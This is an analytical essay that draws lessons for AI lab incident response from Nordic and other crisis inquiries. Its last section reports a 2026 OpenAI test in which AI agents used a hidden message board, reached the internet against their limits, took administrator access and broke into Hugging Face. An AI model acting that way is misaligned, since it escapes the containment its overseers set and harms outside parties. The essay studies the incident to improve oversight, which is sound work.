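A 2014 forest fire in Västmanland county strongly influenced the Swedish arrangement. *Rapport från Skogsbrandsutredningen* (Skogsbrandutredningen, 2015), the official inquiry's report, lets readers compare the growth of the fire with that of the organisation fighting it.

| Date in 2014 | The fire | The command |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | About 30 by 30 metres at the first call, perhaps 150 hectares by evening | Each fire service runs its own operation |
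| 2 August | About 2,000 hectares | The services form a joint staff near the fire but keep separate command centres |
| 4 August | About 4,000 hectares at midday, nearly 14,000 by evening | The fire chiefs agree to ask the county to take over |
| 5 August | Still out of control | The county takes over and appoints one commander |
| 11 August | Under control | |

One person died in the fire and two were seriously injured. The crews arrived about 40 minutes late, with too few people and too little equipment, and the inquiry said they were "a step behind" from the start. Nobody had assessed the risk when the call came in, although the forest fire index was at its extreme level that day. The services joined forces only on the third day, when the need for a strategic overview had become obvious enough.

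The inquiry mainly blamed poor preparation. Municipalities and the county had written plans describing their ability to handle a major accident, but had not done the training, exercises and risk analysis needed to build it. A lab with a well-written safety framework and no rehearsals could be in the same position. Many organisations also held back until it was clear that the fire was an extraordinary event, and the inquiry suggested that Sweden adopt a general principle for making decisions on incomplete information.

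Putting one person in charge solved the problem of divided command, but some participants did not recognise the new staff's way of working. A lab that creates its forward-looking cell halfway through an incident can expect similar confusion. The inquiry can't show how much damage an earlier overview would have prevented, since heat, dry air and rising wind drove the fire on 4 August. In February 2015 the government narrowed the inquiry's task to describing and evaluating the response, so the report deals mostly with problems.

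In the summer of 2018 forest fires burned about 25,000 hectares across Sweden, and other European countries sent crews and aircraft. The inquiry that proposed the later reform, SOU's *En effektivare kommunal räddningstjänst* (2018), finished in June, before the worst fires. The fires made the proposal more urgent but did not prompt it, although people often give them part of the credit for the reform.

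### Command of the whole service

Since 1 January 2022, *SFS 2020:882* (Svensk författningssamling, 2020), which amended the law on accidents, has required every Swedish municipality to maintain overall command of its fire and rescue service at all times. Municipalities may share this function. The same law also deals with the kind of delay that occurred in 2014. If a fire crosses a municipal boundary, the commanders decide which municipality will lead, and if they can't agree, the county decides.

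The unified command system separates overall command from command of a single incident. An incident commander runs the operation at the scene. A duty operations chief, the *driftchef*, runs the day-to-day work of overall command on behalf of a more senior rescue chief. The operations chief follows every operation, distributes crews among them and keeps enough in reserve for new incidents. In a forest fire, for example, the incident commander will want every available engine, but the operations chief has to consider what would be left to cover the town.

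Under ICS, the commander decides whether an incident is large enough to need a planning section. In Sweden, someone is already responsible for the wider view when an emergency call comes in. An AI lab could similarly have an employee on duty who watches all the company's models and the release schedule while the incident commander deals with one misbehaving model. That person could notice, for example, that another team is about to release a model with the same tools.

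The Swedish operations chief, however, usually looks only hours or days ahead, at other emergencies and expected activity. Some of the work is also urgent. The national regulations list eleven tasks for overall command, including launching operations, sending the first crews, informing the public and monitoring developments. Anyone who does all of them has to maintain the overview while dispatching crews.

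### Overview against urgent calls

That conflict reached an administrative court in Förvaltningsrätten i Karlstad's *Mål nr 1098-25* (2026), a judgment of 23 January concerning Kristianstad in southern Sweden. Kristianstad's control centre provides overall command for six municipalities with 186,000 inhabitants. The national civil protection agency (MSB, renamed MCF in 2026) inspected it as part of a review of every such command system in the country.

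The officer on duty in Kristianstad served as operations chief. At night and at weekends, that officer had two operators, who also answered personal safety alarms for several municipalities. The service estimated that only about 10 percent of the centre's work concerned fire and rescue. Inspectors who visited in March 2024 and talked through two scenarios with the staff found that, in complex cases, the officer got involved in every tactical choice of resources and listened in on emergency calls that were hard to assess. The agency concluded that the officer would become a bottleneck and might have to concentrate entirely on urgent tasks, leaving nobody to keep track of the overall situation.

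In February 2025 the agency ordered the municipality to fix this by 1 June 2026, so that the operations chief could lead without interruption and always be able to follow up the whole system and watch the surroundings. The municipality appealed, saying that the centre handled almost 4,700 events a year, of which just over four were complex, and that supporting these took the operations chief little more than an hour in total. It said it could call in more people quickly and that a new computer system now suggested which crews to send. It also complained that the agency had not specified in the order exactly what was wrong.

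The court rejected the appeal. The agency had named the missing ability and could let the municipality decide how to supply it. The judge accepted that the municipality had made improvements, but the municipality had not shown that these relieved the operations chief of other tasks in a structural and lasting way.

The municipality argued against paying for the extra capacity every night because fewer than one event in a thousand had needed it. Any lab's finance department might argue the same. The agency answered that complex events are by nature rare and unpredictable, and that the law exists mainly because of them. Experience with ordinary calls is weak evidence of whether the arrangement will work in a complex event.

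The Kristianstad inspection is the most direct evidence from the Nordic countries that naming someone to keep the overview is not enough. The role had a title, a legal basis and a handbook, but the inspectors still found a risk that urgent work would displace it. They based this finding on documents, conversations and scenarios, and did not describe a fire that went badly because of the problem. They also found that the service could credibly reinforce its command over a longer period, and asked for no change to that arrangement. The weakness was in the first hour, before most labs would think of forming a cell.

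For an AI regulator, the order is a useful model of how to require foresight without dictating how a lab organises its staff. A rule could require a named person to be free to follow later consequences during an incident, and let the lab choose between a cell, a planner and a rota. The pace is less encouraging, because a leading lab would have replaced its models several times in the nearly three years between the agency's first letter in February 2023 and the judgment.

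### Planning for other developments

Swedish staffs call events that would overturn their current plan *omfall*. While the response follows the most likely course, some of the staff identify a few other ways the situation could develop, decide which signs would show that one of them had begun, and plan what to do in each case. American military officers would call such a plan a branch.

Suppose a lab believes that criminals used stolen accounts to attack a company. One omfall is that the model carried out part of the attack without being asked. The sign might be logged activity after the last instruction from the stolen accounts, and the prepared action might be to suspend the model's access to outside systems. Writing this down takes perhaps half an hour. It also lets staff doubt the main explanation without accusing anyone of a mistake, which responds to Weick's worry about early commitments.

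Omfall planning is doctrine, but there is little evidence on how often Swedish staffs do it well under pressure. In tabletop exercises, Swedish incident commanders have shown reasonable competence overall but a poor tactical understanding of large, complex fires. This matters for omfall planning because staff can only write a good list of alternatives if they know how such events tend to develop.

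The rules for Swedish crisis management are still changing. The current national framework for command and coordination is *Gemensamma grunder*, which MCF developed over three years with more than 60 other organisations. In July, the Swedish government announced stricter preparedness requirements for municipalities and regions (Regeringen, 2026). The bill, *Kommuners och regioners grundläggande beredskap inför kris och krig* (Regeringen, 2026), followed on 6 October and covers their general readiness for crisis and war, well beyond the fire services.

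### Norway's first question

Norwegian responders estimate the worst realistic outcome before they decide what to do. Offshore Norge's *Veileder tavleføring for beredskapsledelse (1.linje)*, a guide for emergency teams on oil and gas installations, calls this the proactive method. The estimate has to be "realistic, but ambitious", so that the team can stay ahead of events.

The team works at a board with fixed headings. An earlier version of Offshore Norge's guide gives their order:

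1. The situation, including when it began and which early actions are already under way.
2. The accident potential, meaning how badly things could go for people, the environment and equipment.
3. The actions that this potential calls for.
4. The people and equipment the team needs, inside and outside the company.
5. Who else to alert, starting with any help that is already close by.
6. Whether the present level of shutdown is sufficient.
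7. The weather, which may make things better or worse.

The order matters because the team plans for the incident's potential rather than its present state. If a small gas leak has not yet been stopped, a team planning only for a leak sends two technicians. A team planning for an explosion also counts everyone on board, moves them away from the area and requests helicopters, which may need an hour to arrive. If the technicians close the valve ten minutes later, the helicopters turn back.

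A lab could adopt the second heading, accident potential, almost unchanged. When a model breaks into one company's network, the team would write "every customer's copy can do this" under that heading, then call in a night shift and warn the cloud provider before knowing whether it was true. This is a sensible way to avoid the mistake made in Västmanland in 2014, when the first crews were too few for what the fire could become. The heading requires no extra staff, and the team would consider it even when nobody is about to act, unlike the three questions for British fire commanders.

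But the method uses the worst case to guide decisions about the present event, so a fault in next year's model would not appear on the board unless the lab added a heading for it. Calling in staff for a worst case that rarely happens would also take a lab's strategists away from their work, whereas an offshore crew has little other work to do during a gas leak. And the guides offer no evidence that teams who follow them do better.

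Norway's fire services also have a unified command system, set out in *Veileder om enhetlig ledelsessystem (ELS)* (2011), a guide from the civil protection directorate (DSB). It covers fire, rescue and acute pollution, and borrows from ICS. Sweden's unified system is also abbreviated ELS, but it differs in being built around a permanent overall command, which Norway's guide does not require.

### What two Norwegian commissions found

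On 22 July 2011 a terrorist set off a bomb in the government quarter in Oslo, killing eight people, and then drove to the island of Utøya, where he shot and killed 69 more at a political youth camp. The 22 July Commission, which reported in August 2012, found that the police had received vital information about ten minutes after the explosion, when a witness telephoned with a description of an armed man in a police-like uniform and the registration number of his van. An operator wrote it on a note and took it to the operations centre. Nobody called the witness back for some 20 minutes, and the police did not issue a nationwide alert until more than an hour after the bomb.

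The centre was overwhelmed with calls about the explosion. The note was about what might come next, while other people needed help immediately. A forward-looking cell is meant for situations very like this one. One person with no duties at the bomb site could have spent those 20 minutes considering whether there would be a second attack. A simpler fix might also have worked. Offshore teams write down when an action leaves the room and again when somebody confirms that it is done, which makes an unconfirmed note hard to overlook.

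The commission put more weight on leadership, cooperation and attitudes than on a shortage of resources. Its best-known conclusion, cited by Løberg (2020) in a master's thesis on national crisis coordination, was that the resources "did not find each other". Løberg also reports that the civil protection directorate reviewed evaluations of exercises and real events from 2006 to 2015 and kept finding the same weaknesses in information sharing, communication and cooperation. That period includes 2011, the year of the attacks, and the four years after it, so the commission's report evidently did not fix the problem. When Løberg wrote, Norway still had no fixed organisation at the national operational level.

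Norway's Corona Commission judged in its first report, published in April 2021, that the authorities had on the whole handled the pandemic well but had been badly prepared for a crisis they knew was likely. Its criticism of autumn 2020 is the most relevant to long-range planning. Ministers had no plan for dealing with infection from abroad when the second wave reached Europe, even though the first wave was long over, the government had published a long-term strategy, and they had had a quiet summer in which to think.

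Tunnel vision in the first days can't explain why the same people did not prepare for this particular return of the virus, because by then the emergency had eased and they had time. A cell that closes when containment ends would already have closed. A lab that has just restored a model after an incident is in a similar position, in that the urgency has passed, everyone is behind on other work, and nobody is asking how the problem might come back by a different route. This favours giving that question to the standing strategy team, with a deadline for answering it.

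### Finland's exit group

Finland has the clearest Nordic example of a separate group planning ahead while others ran the response. The government declared a state of emergency in mid-March 2020. On 8 April, the Prime Minister's Office appointed a working group to plan the way out of the crisis (INGSA, *Working group appointed for post-COVID recovery*, 2020). Martti Hetemäki, the most senior civil servant at the Ministry of Finance, led it.

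According to Häggman, of the Finnish trade union confederation STTK, the group consisted of the permanent secretaries, the top officials of the ministries. They had until 1 May to deliver the exit plan and until 31 May to propose measures for the aftermath. Unions and employers sat in a sub-group, which could consult a panel of scientists from several fields.

Meanwhile, the ministries kept managing the epidemic. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Hallitus päivitti Suomen koronavirusstrategiaa* describes that spring's strategy of lifting restrictions step by step while testing, tracing, isolating and treating. The exit group had to work out when and in what order to lift them. According to Finland Today's *The government to begin lifting restrictions against the coronavirus spread*, the group worked only on exit and reconstruction, and the government based its decisions on the group's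 80-page plan. The government decided on a "hybrid strategy" on 4 May, three days after the deadline.

Several features probably helped. Like the White Team on Apollo 13, the group did not have to convince anyone that its task mattered, because everyone knew the restrictions would have to end. It had a deadline and someone who needed its answer by then. Its members were also senior enough for ministers to listen to them.

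The permanent secretaries working on Finland's exit plan still had ministries to run, and several of those ministries were in the middle of the response. So Finland separated planning from response more than it separated the people doing them. Lagadec would have kept such officials out. He gives less weight to an advantage of the Finnish choice, which is that the people who wrote the plan would also have to carry it out. At a lab, this would mean asking the heads of research, security and policy to spend two hours a day on the restart plan. That would cost less than a separate cell, but it depends on them keeping those two hours free of other work.

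It is hard to say how much difference the group made, because the government would have needed an exit plan in any case and other people were writing them. A group at the business federation EK finished *A plan for Finland's way out of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) on 29 April, two days before Hetemäki's deadline. A separate group of economists assessed the economic damage and raised questions about employment, education and taxes, but took no position on individual measures (Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, *Vihriälä working group*). Outsiders could do this work because most of the facts about the epidemic were public. They could do much less during an AI incident, when the logs are confidential.

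The group's later history shows the risk of closing dates. Finnish Government's *Government updates policies on border issues, remote working and recommendations* (2020) reports that in June the government extended the permanent secretaries' follow-up group to 15 September and announced new working groups on four themes: public-sector productivity, the international economy and green growth, skills and digitalisation, and resilience and preparedness. Only the last has much to do with another epidemic, and the work was due to end just as infections were rising again in much of Europe. A lab's cell could drift in the same way, from deciding when to restore the model to reviewing the company's strategy in general.

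Finland also gave its first pandemic inquiry to the Safety Investigation Authority, which normally investigates air, rail and sea accidents. In its 2021 report on the first phase of the epidemic, the authority found weaknesses in how central government organised its crisis management, including unclear responsibilities, and recommended improvements. These findings are a reason not to take the exit group's speed as a sign that the whole system was working well.

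### Denmark's operational staff

Denmark has the kind of fixed national body that Løberg found missing in Norway. The National Operational Staff, NOST, brings together the police, the armed forces, the emergency management agency and any other authorities needed in a particular crisis. The national police chaired it in 2020. Its members build a common picture of the situation and coordinate their agencies' work, which should prevent failures where available resources aren't brought together.

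Looking ahead requires more than a common picture of the present, and Danish guidance covers the rest mainly at other levels. *Retningslinjer for indsatsledelse* (2023), the incident-scene guidelines from Denmark's emergency management agency (Beredskabsstyrelsen), rests on a tradition of close cooperation between authorities. Another of the agency's texts includes an example of scenario analysis and an extract from Swedish command doctrine, so the countries share ideas even where their laws differ. Denmark created a ministry for public security and preparedness in August 2024, so later descriptions of who leads what may not match those of 2020.

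In June 2020 the Danish parliament ordered an independent review of the first months of the pandemic, led by the political scientist Jørgen Grønnegård Christensen. Aarhus University's *Covid-19 report delivered to the Danish Parliament* gives the review's scope as January to April 2020. The 595-page report, Folketinget's *Håndteringen af covid-19 i foråret 2020* (2021), is mostly about decisions at a higher level than NOST, so it covers how leaders treat advice more than how well the operational staff worked.

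The review described a very centralised process around the prime minister. When Mette Frederiksen announced the first lockdown on 11 March, she appealed to a precautionary principle and presented the closures as the authorities' recommendation. The director of the health authority, Søren Brostrøm, stood beside her at the press conference but did not support the lockdown. The review made this discrepancy one of its central criticisms.

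Frederiksen may well have been right to act. A leader can decide against the experts when waiting is dangerous, and nobody could be sure in March 2020. But the announcement hid the disagreement, so the public and parliament could not weigh it. A chief executive who overrules a cell and then tells the board that "the safety team recommended this" hides the disagreement in the same way. Keeping dated written advice and recording the decision separately would make such disagreements harder to hide.

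A later Danish decision shows that a government acting quickly can fail to check whether its decision is lawful. On 4 November 2020 the government announced the culling of every mink in the country, because a variant of the coronavirus had spread on mink farms. It had no legal authority to order the killing of healthy animals outside the affected areas. A commission of inquiry reported in June 2022 that the prime minister's statements at the press conference had been grossly misleading, though it did not find that she had known this. One person with a free evening could have insisted on checking the law, but everyone in a hurried meeting can assume that somebody else has done so.

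### Who advises the decision-maker

Denmark and Norway closed schools and much else on 11 and 12 March 2020, decisions that Christensen and Mortensen (2021) compare. Denmark's prime minister went further than the health authority wanted, while in Norway the Directorate of Health formally made the decision. Norway's Corona Commission thought the government should have made it, given how much the closures restricted people's lives.

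Sweden, by contrast, relied mainly on voluntary measures. In its final report, published in February 2022, the country's Corona Commission accepted much of that approach but thought Sweden should have taken more forceful measures in the first weeks. It criticized the government's leadership more harshly, saying the government should have taken charge of the whole crisis from the beginning but had depended too heavily on the Public Health Agency, whose assessments were ultimately the responsibility of one person, its director-general.

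Christensen, who chaired the Danish review, made a similar point in an interview with Holmström (2021) of the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. He said that Sweden lacked the useful tension between two expert bodies that each give advice from their own point of view, and that competing views did not reach the decision-makers in spring 2020. He was judging a neighbouring country from documents, but the Swedish commission, which had more access, came to much the same view a year later.

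Sweden's experience suggests that outside challenge matters even when nobody is short of time. The Swedish agency's epidemiologists spent nearly all their time thinking ahead, but the government heard only one answer and had nobody of its own to test it. Denmark's experience suggests that a leader who does receive a second opinion may still use it selectively.

A lab cannot use the death figures to determine which arrangement was best. A chart with Holmström's article shows far more Covid deaths per head in Sweden than in its neighbours in the first half of 2020, but Sweden's excess mortality from 2020 to 2022 was among the lowest in Europe. The four countries also differed in how early and how widely the virus arrived, in their care homes and in what their laws allowed them to close, and none of them tried the same measures with a different planning staff.

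## What accident and pandemic inquiries found about lost foresight

The Nordic commissions had to judge whole governments, whereas investigators of a single accident can sometimes establish almost minute by minute what people knew and what else was occupying their attention. The Dutch and British Covid inquiries traced similar losses of foresight over months.

| Crisis | What held attention | What people missed | When they could have known | Main advice on foresight |
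|---|---|---|---|---|
| United 173, 1978 | A landing-gear fault | Fuel running out | Throughout | Train captains to listen and crews to speak up |
| Netherlands, 2020 | Infections and intensive-care beds | Deaths in nursing homes, then the second wave | Early spring and summer, from incomplete signs | Separate advice on acute and long-term problems |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | Containing the virus | How widely it had spread | Unclear in early March | Separate strategy and operations groups |
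| Columbia, 2003 | The mission and later launches | A hole in the wing | Within days, with the right images | Routine images and an independent engineering authority |

### An hour over Portland

On 28 December 1978 the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 lowered the landing gear on the approach to Portland, Oregon, and felt a thump. The green light for the nose gear came on, but the others did not. The captain broke off the approach, and the aircraft circled near the airport for about an hour. It then ran out of fuel and crashed about six nautical miles from the airport, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). Ten of the 189 people on board died.

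The crew went through every available emergency check, including looking at the wing indicators that show whether the landing gear has locked. Then they prepared the cabin for a crash landing. The captain told the airline's maintenance staff that he had about 7,000 pounds of fuel and would circle for another 15 or 20 minutes. He didn't want to hurry the flight attendants, so he gave them no time limit, and he didn't ask how long they would need.

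Anyone could have worked out before take-off when the aircraft would run out of fuel. It carried enough to reach Portland, where it was due at 17:13, plus a 45-minute reserve and about 20 minutes for contingencies. That gave it until roughly 18:18, and it crashed at about 18:15.

The crew was also thinking about fuel. In the minutes before 17:49, the first officer asked about it twice, and warning lights on the fuel pumps began to blink, which happens when about 5,000 pounds remain. When the captain planned on another 15 minutes, the flight engineer answered "Not enough" and warned that they would run very low. The captain kept to his plan and a little later sent the flight engineer to check on the cabin. When the engineer reported about 3,000 pounds, the aircraft was only five nautical miles from the airport, but the captain replied with instructions for the pumps in case the gear collapsed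 on landing. The aircraft then flew away from the airport again and was about 17 miles out when the first engine failed. The first officer told the captain that the cause was fuel.

The crew's tunnel vision differed somewhat from the kind Easterbrook described, because the fuel figure kept coming up. They never converted pounds of fuel into minutes of flying time, or those minutes into a time by which they had to land. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the landing gear, and added that the other two crew members either did not grasp how critical the fuel was or failed to get their concern across. It recommended training captains to draw on their crews and crews to be more assertive. Flying's *A Watershed Event* credits the accident with the spread of crew resource management, the training mentioned earlier as a remedy for threat rigidity.

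The flight engineer was acting as a planner inside the response. He had the right fuel figure and warned of the problem about fifteen minutes before the engines began to fail. A second planner would probably have made little difference, but a rule to land by 18:00 whatever the state of the landing gear might have helped. Similarly, the person who keeps the release calendar at a lab can remind a busy incident commander every morning about a model due out in nine days, but the commander may not listen. If the release stops automatically unless somebody has reviewed it by the fifth day, the safeguard doesn't depend on the commander's attention.

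### Hospitals and nursing homes in the Netherlands

The Dutch Safety Board's *Approach to COVID-19 crisis Part 1* (2022) covers the pandemic up to September 2020, by which time about 10,000 people in the Netherlands had died. The Board, an independent body that investigates accidents and disasters, found that ministers concentrated on infections and on keeping hospitals, especially intensive-care wards, from filling up. Protecting vulnerable people was one of the government's three stated aims, but about half of those who died lived in nursing homes.

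On 7 February 2020, the World Health Organization warned of a coming worldwide shortage of protective equipment. This was 20 days before the first Dutch patient tested positive, but the Dutch government did not immediately prepare for a shortage at home. From March, reports from abroad suggested that older people could have the virus with unusual symptoms or none, and Dutch nursing homes soon noticed the same. The Outbreak Management Team, the infectious-disease experts who advised the government, did not recommend preventive use of protective equipment in nursing homes until August, after further studies.

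Part of the explanation is that hospitals supplied figures on admissions and intensive-care beds, while nursing homes had few tests and officials counted a death as Covid only if the person had tested positive. Ministers and their advisers fully understood the urgency only when nursing homes started to produce their own figures. Another part is that the chair of the Outbreak Management Team attended nearly every crisis meeting, while the groups that advised on wider social effects had no formal place in the system.

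A forward-looking cell that worked from the same figures as the responders might well have missed the nursing homes too. An AI lab may count the accounts it blocks each day, while the early sign of something worse may be three strange transcripts that an engineer mentioned over lunch. A cell needs to read some raw cases and ask which groups of users or systems produce no data.

In late June 2020 the Dutch government replaced its national crisis structure with a smaller programme for the longer term. Infections rose again over the summer. Regional authorities asked for national direction, but they had lost their seat in the central committee when the old structure closed. The new programme could not deal with acute problems, and officials were still setting it up when the second wave arrived. Nobody had set criteria for bringing the crisis structure back. The government had handled acute response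 and long-term planning one after the other, and each structure failed at the work it wasn't designed for. An all-hands response at an AI lab uses the same sequence, leaving strategy until the incident ends.

The Dutch Safety Board recommended "parallel and separate advice on acute and long term problems", with ministers explicitly weighing both. Of the inquiries considered here, this one came closest to recommending a forward-looking cell. The Board also wanted the government to keep working through scenarios during a crisis, including unlikely ones with severe consequences, which resembles the Swedish practice of planning for *omfall*.

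In the third and last part of its investigation, *Approach to COVID-19 crisis*, the Dutch Safety Board concluded that the government had kept its short-term strategy for too long, even after the health emergency had become a long social crisis. Advice had apparently not been enough, and the Board's recommendations now included ministerial-level responsibility for the long-term perspective, as one of several themes that cross departments (Dutch Safety Board, 2023). For a lab, that would mean naming an executive who has to answer for later consequences, as well as a team that writes about them.

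The government accepted the first report's conclusions within six weeks. In *Netherlands’ crisis response not yet structurally improved*, the Dutch Safety Board later complained that too little action had followed, though its closing letter of December 2023 acknowledged some steps in the right direction. Nobody appears to have tried separate advice in a comparable Dutch crisis yet, so the recommendation remains a reasoned proposal.

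### Britain's strategy and operations groups

The UK Covid inquiry examined a case in which a separate team might not have seen the danger either. Containment had failed by 12 March 2020, but the government's scientific advisers did not recommend abandoning it because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading, according to the BBC's summary of the inquiry's findings. No available data showed the true number of infections, but a separate team could still have asked what the government would do if it were ten times the known number. Dunton (2025) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that the inquiry found the failure to act sooner could have cost more than 20,000 lives.

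*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the inquiry's report on core decision-making, also found a structural problem in how the UK government handles emergencies. The government uses COBR, a system of meetings that suits short, acute events, and had no plan for recognising when a short emergency had become a long one. Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, recommended that COBR handle the start of a pandemic and then give way to two groups. A strategy group would set the overall approach and decide on major steps such as entering or leaving a lockdown, and an operational group would decide how to carry them out.

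This differs from a forward-looking cell because the people looking ahead are in charge, so nobody can ignore their memos. But they also have to take the most urgent decisions, like the officials in the Welsh exercises. The closing lessons of Hallett's inquiry call for considering short-term and long-term effects together and reassessing them regularly during the emergency. Even when different people work on each, somebody at the top still has to consider the results together.

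The inquiry's account of the other three governments shows that a heading in a template can get later consequences mentioned without giving them any weight. In April 2020 Scotland published a framework that recognised four kinds of harm: from the virus itself, to other health care, to society and to the economy. Ministers began using it within days, but they treated limiting the spread as always the first priority, and Hallett concluded that their analysis of the other harms could have been more sophisticated.

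Wales used something closer to a preset rule. In May 2020 it announced indicators, called "circuit breakers", that would trigger a decision on bringing restrictions back. The figures crossed those levels in the autumn, and this became an integral part of the advice for the short lockdown in October. The Netherlands had no such criteria that summer. The Welsh indicators required ministers to decide but set no deadline, so a lab that copied them should add one.

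Northern Ireland had trained 85 civil servants to staff an emergency hub, but only two volunteered. The head of the civil service had no power to order the others to go. Lagadec's model depends on a trained pool of this kind, so a lab that sets one up should decide in advance who can release the pool's members from their ordinary work and whether their managers can refuse.

The UK government (2026) replied in March 2026 that it broadly agreed with the inquiry. Much of its answer on structures relies on *The Amber Book* (UK government, 2025), its guidance on managing crises in central government. Officials had already reached a similar design when they rewrote the guidance in April 2025, almost seven months before Hallett's report recommended one. The default is now two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations. In long crises, a Cabinet Office taskforce also coordinates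 strategy, policy and data.

The default is not binding, because the prime minister of the day will choose the committees on the advice of the most senior civil servant. In its reply, the government also promised only to consider moving to a taskforce after the initial phase. It set no threshold for the move, although Hallett had asked how ministers would know when to make it. A national exercise in September and October 2025 tested key elements of the taskforce, and the government promised to publish the findings in winter 2026. An exercise can test whether people know their roles, but not whether a strategy committee will still be thinking about the next year in the fifth month of a real emergency.

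### Columbia: the engineers who asked for pictures

The Columbia accident is the main case against expecting too much from separating safety analysis from operations. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Analysts saw the impact on film the next day. NASA and its contractors formed a group of engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, to work out how serious it was. The engineers knew the subject, had no part in running the flight, and were asking the right question two weeks before the shuttle was due to land.

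The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that engineers who needed to see the shuttle's wing had made three separate requests for images of it in orbit. The US military might have been able to take them, but none of the requests produced any. One request had informally reached the Defense Department, but the head of the mission management team cancelled it after asking who required the images and getting no clear answer. Managers wanted proof that the images were necessary, but the images were the best way for engineers to get that proof.

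The team assessing the foam strike on Columbia relied on a computer model that was not designed for a piece of foam that large. The team reported no threat to the flight, and others left out most of its doubts when they summarised the work for senior managers. Those managers met five times during the 16-day mission, although the rules called for daily meetings. Foam had hit shuttles before without disaster, and the managers had come to see such strikes mainly as a repair job for after landing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the hole the foam had made, and Columbia broke up over Texas, killing all seven astronauts. In a study requested by the investigators, NASA concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if managers had recognised the damage early enough.

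Columbia's managers did think ahead, but they focused on plans that had a deadline and a budget. One reason they cared about foam was its effect on the schedule of later launches. A lab with a release schedule could likewise treat a warning about the model it is about to release as a scheduling problem.

A cell that only advises could easily end up like the debris team. Having such a team may even make things worse, because managers can stop worrying about a problem once they know specialists are looking into it. Read-only access to the incident log isn't always enough either. The evidence the debris team needed did not exist yet, and someone had to collect it. For a lab, the equivalent is running a new test on the suspect model, or keeping a server that the responders want to wipe. The cell could be allowed a small number of such requests, each of which would go ahead unless the commander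 gave the chief executive a written reason for stopping it.

The investigators recommended requiring images of every shuttle in orbit. They also proposed an independent engineering authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedules or costs. With these changes, people who had doubts could use the images or go to the authority without first having to win an argument.

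The Columbia debris team did not report directly to the head of NASA, so the case doesn't show that a cell reporting directly to a chief executive would fail. Apollo 13's White Team was as separate as the debris team, but it had authority and a task whose importance nobody disputed.

### How far to trust an inquiry

Inquiries have better evidence than almost anyone else who studies crises, because they can obtain private messages, recordings and minutes, and question the people involved. Their findings on who knew what, and when, therefore deserve a good deal of trust. For example, the cockpit recording from Flight 173 shows that the crew discussed fuel, regardless of what any survivor remembered.

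The inquiries' explanations are less reliable, because investigators already know the outcome. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told the result judged it more likely than those who weren't, even though Fischhoff had asked them to answer as if they didn't know. An investigator who reads a government's papers from February 2020 will quickly notice the warning about protective equipment. To judge whether ministers should have acted on it, the investigator would also have to count the other warnings they received that month about problems that never occurred. The Dutch summary doesn't include such a count. The same caution applies to companies' investigations of themselves, including OpenAI's account of the signals it missed in 2026.

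Selection is a separate problem. Suppose 100 crews circle because of a landing-gear fault, 30 of them become preoccupied with it, and one of those 30 crashes. An accident board will find preoccupation in every crash it investigates, and nobody will write a report on the other 29 crews. A preoccupied crew's risk of crashing is one in 30, which is still worth preventing but justifies much less effort than someone reading only the accident reports would think. A long hold with a gear fault isn't fatal by itself. In September 2005 JetBlue Flight 292, its nose wheels turned sideways, circled over southern California for about three hours to burn off fuel, then landed in Los Angeles without injury to any of the 146 people on board. A lab would learn more from comparing what the two crews did about fuel than from either case alone.

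Selection also affects the evidence about separate teams. People remember the debris team because the shuttle broke up and the White Team because the astronauts came home. Many other groups must have worked on a later problem during an emergency, given useful or useless advice, and been forgotten. Without records of those groups, nobody can estimate how often a separate team changes a decision.

The Dutch case is slightly stronger evidence than most because it allows a comparison within one government. During the same pandemic, that government struggled first with a structure built for the acute phase and then with one built for the long term. Still, any structure might have looked bad in 2020. Neither Covid inquiry tested its proposed remedy against a country that already had separate strategic advice, so their recommendations reflect experienced investigators' judgment about what would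 help.

A lab can avoid some of these problems by reviewing incidents that ended well as carefully as those that ended badly. Reviewers could start with only the information that responders had at a given hour and write down what they would have done before learning the outcome. They could also record every warning that arrived during the incident, including the false ones. After ten such reviews, the lab would know roughly how many false alarms its staff had to read for each warning that mattered.

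## How AI developers handled the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the Hugging Face incident more than six weeks before the break-in. The incident grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran many copies of several models as agents, each with its own task. The agents should have had no contact with the open internet or one another. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

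The sequence below comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
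| 5 July | The internal service that hosted the board had failed, and responders found unauthorised administrator access | They opened a security incident, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new warning | They restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| 10–13 July | No alert, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
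| 19 July | A new alert about unusual account activity | They began stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials in the agents' files matched Hugging Face's records | They told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that they "should have", and it acknowledges weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings.

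No outsider has checked OpenAI's account of its own investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, but their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, did not cover OpenAI's investigation process.

### Tunnel vision or missing reports

Tunnel vision fits the events of 5 July best. The visible problem was an outage, and responders had a rebuilt service online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. They treated the unauthorised access much as they would an ordinary break-in, by blocking the route, revoking credentials and reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Threat rigidity predicts such reliance on a practised response. The repair did not explain why agents in a test had made themselves administrators, or show whether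 they would find another way in once the test resumed. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

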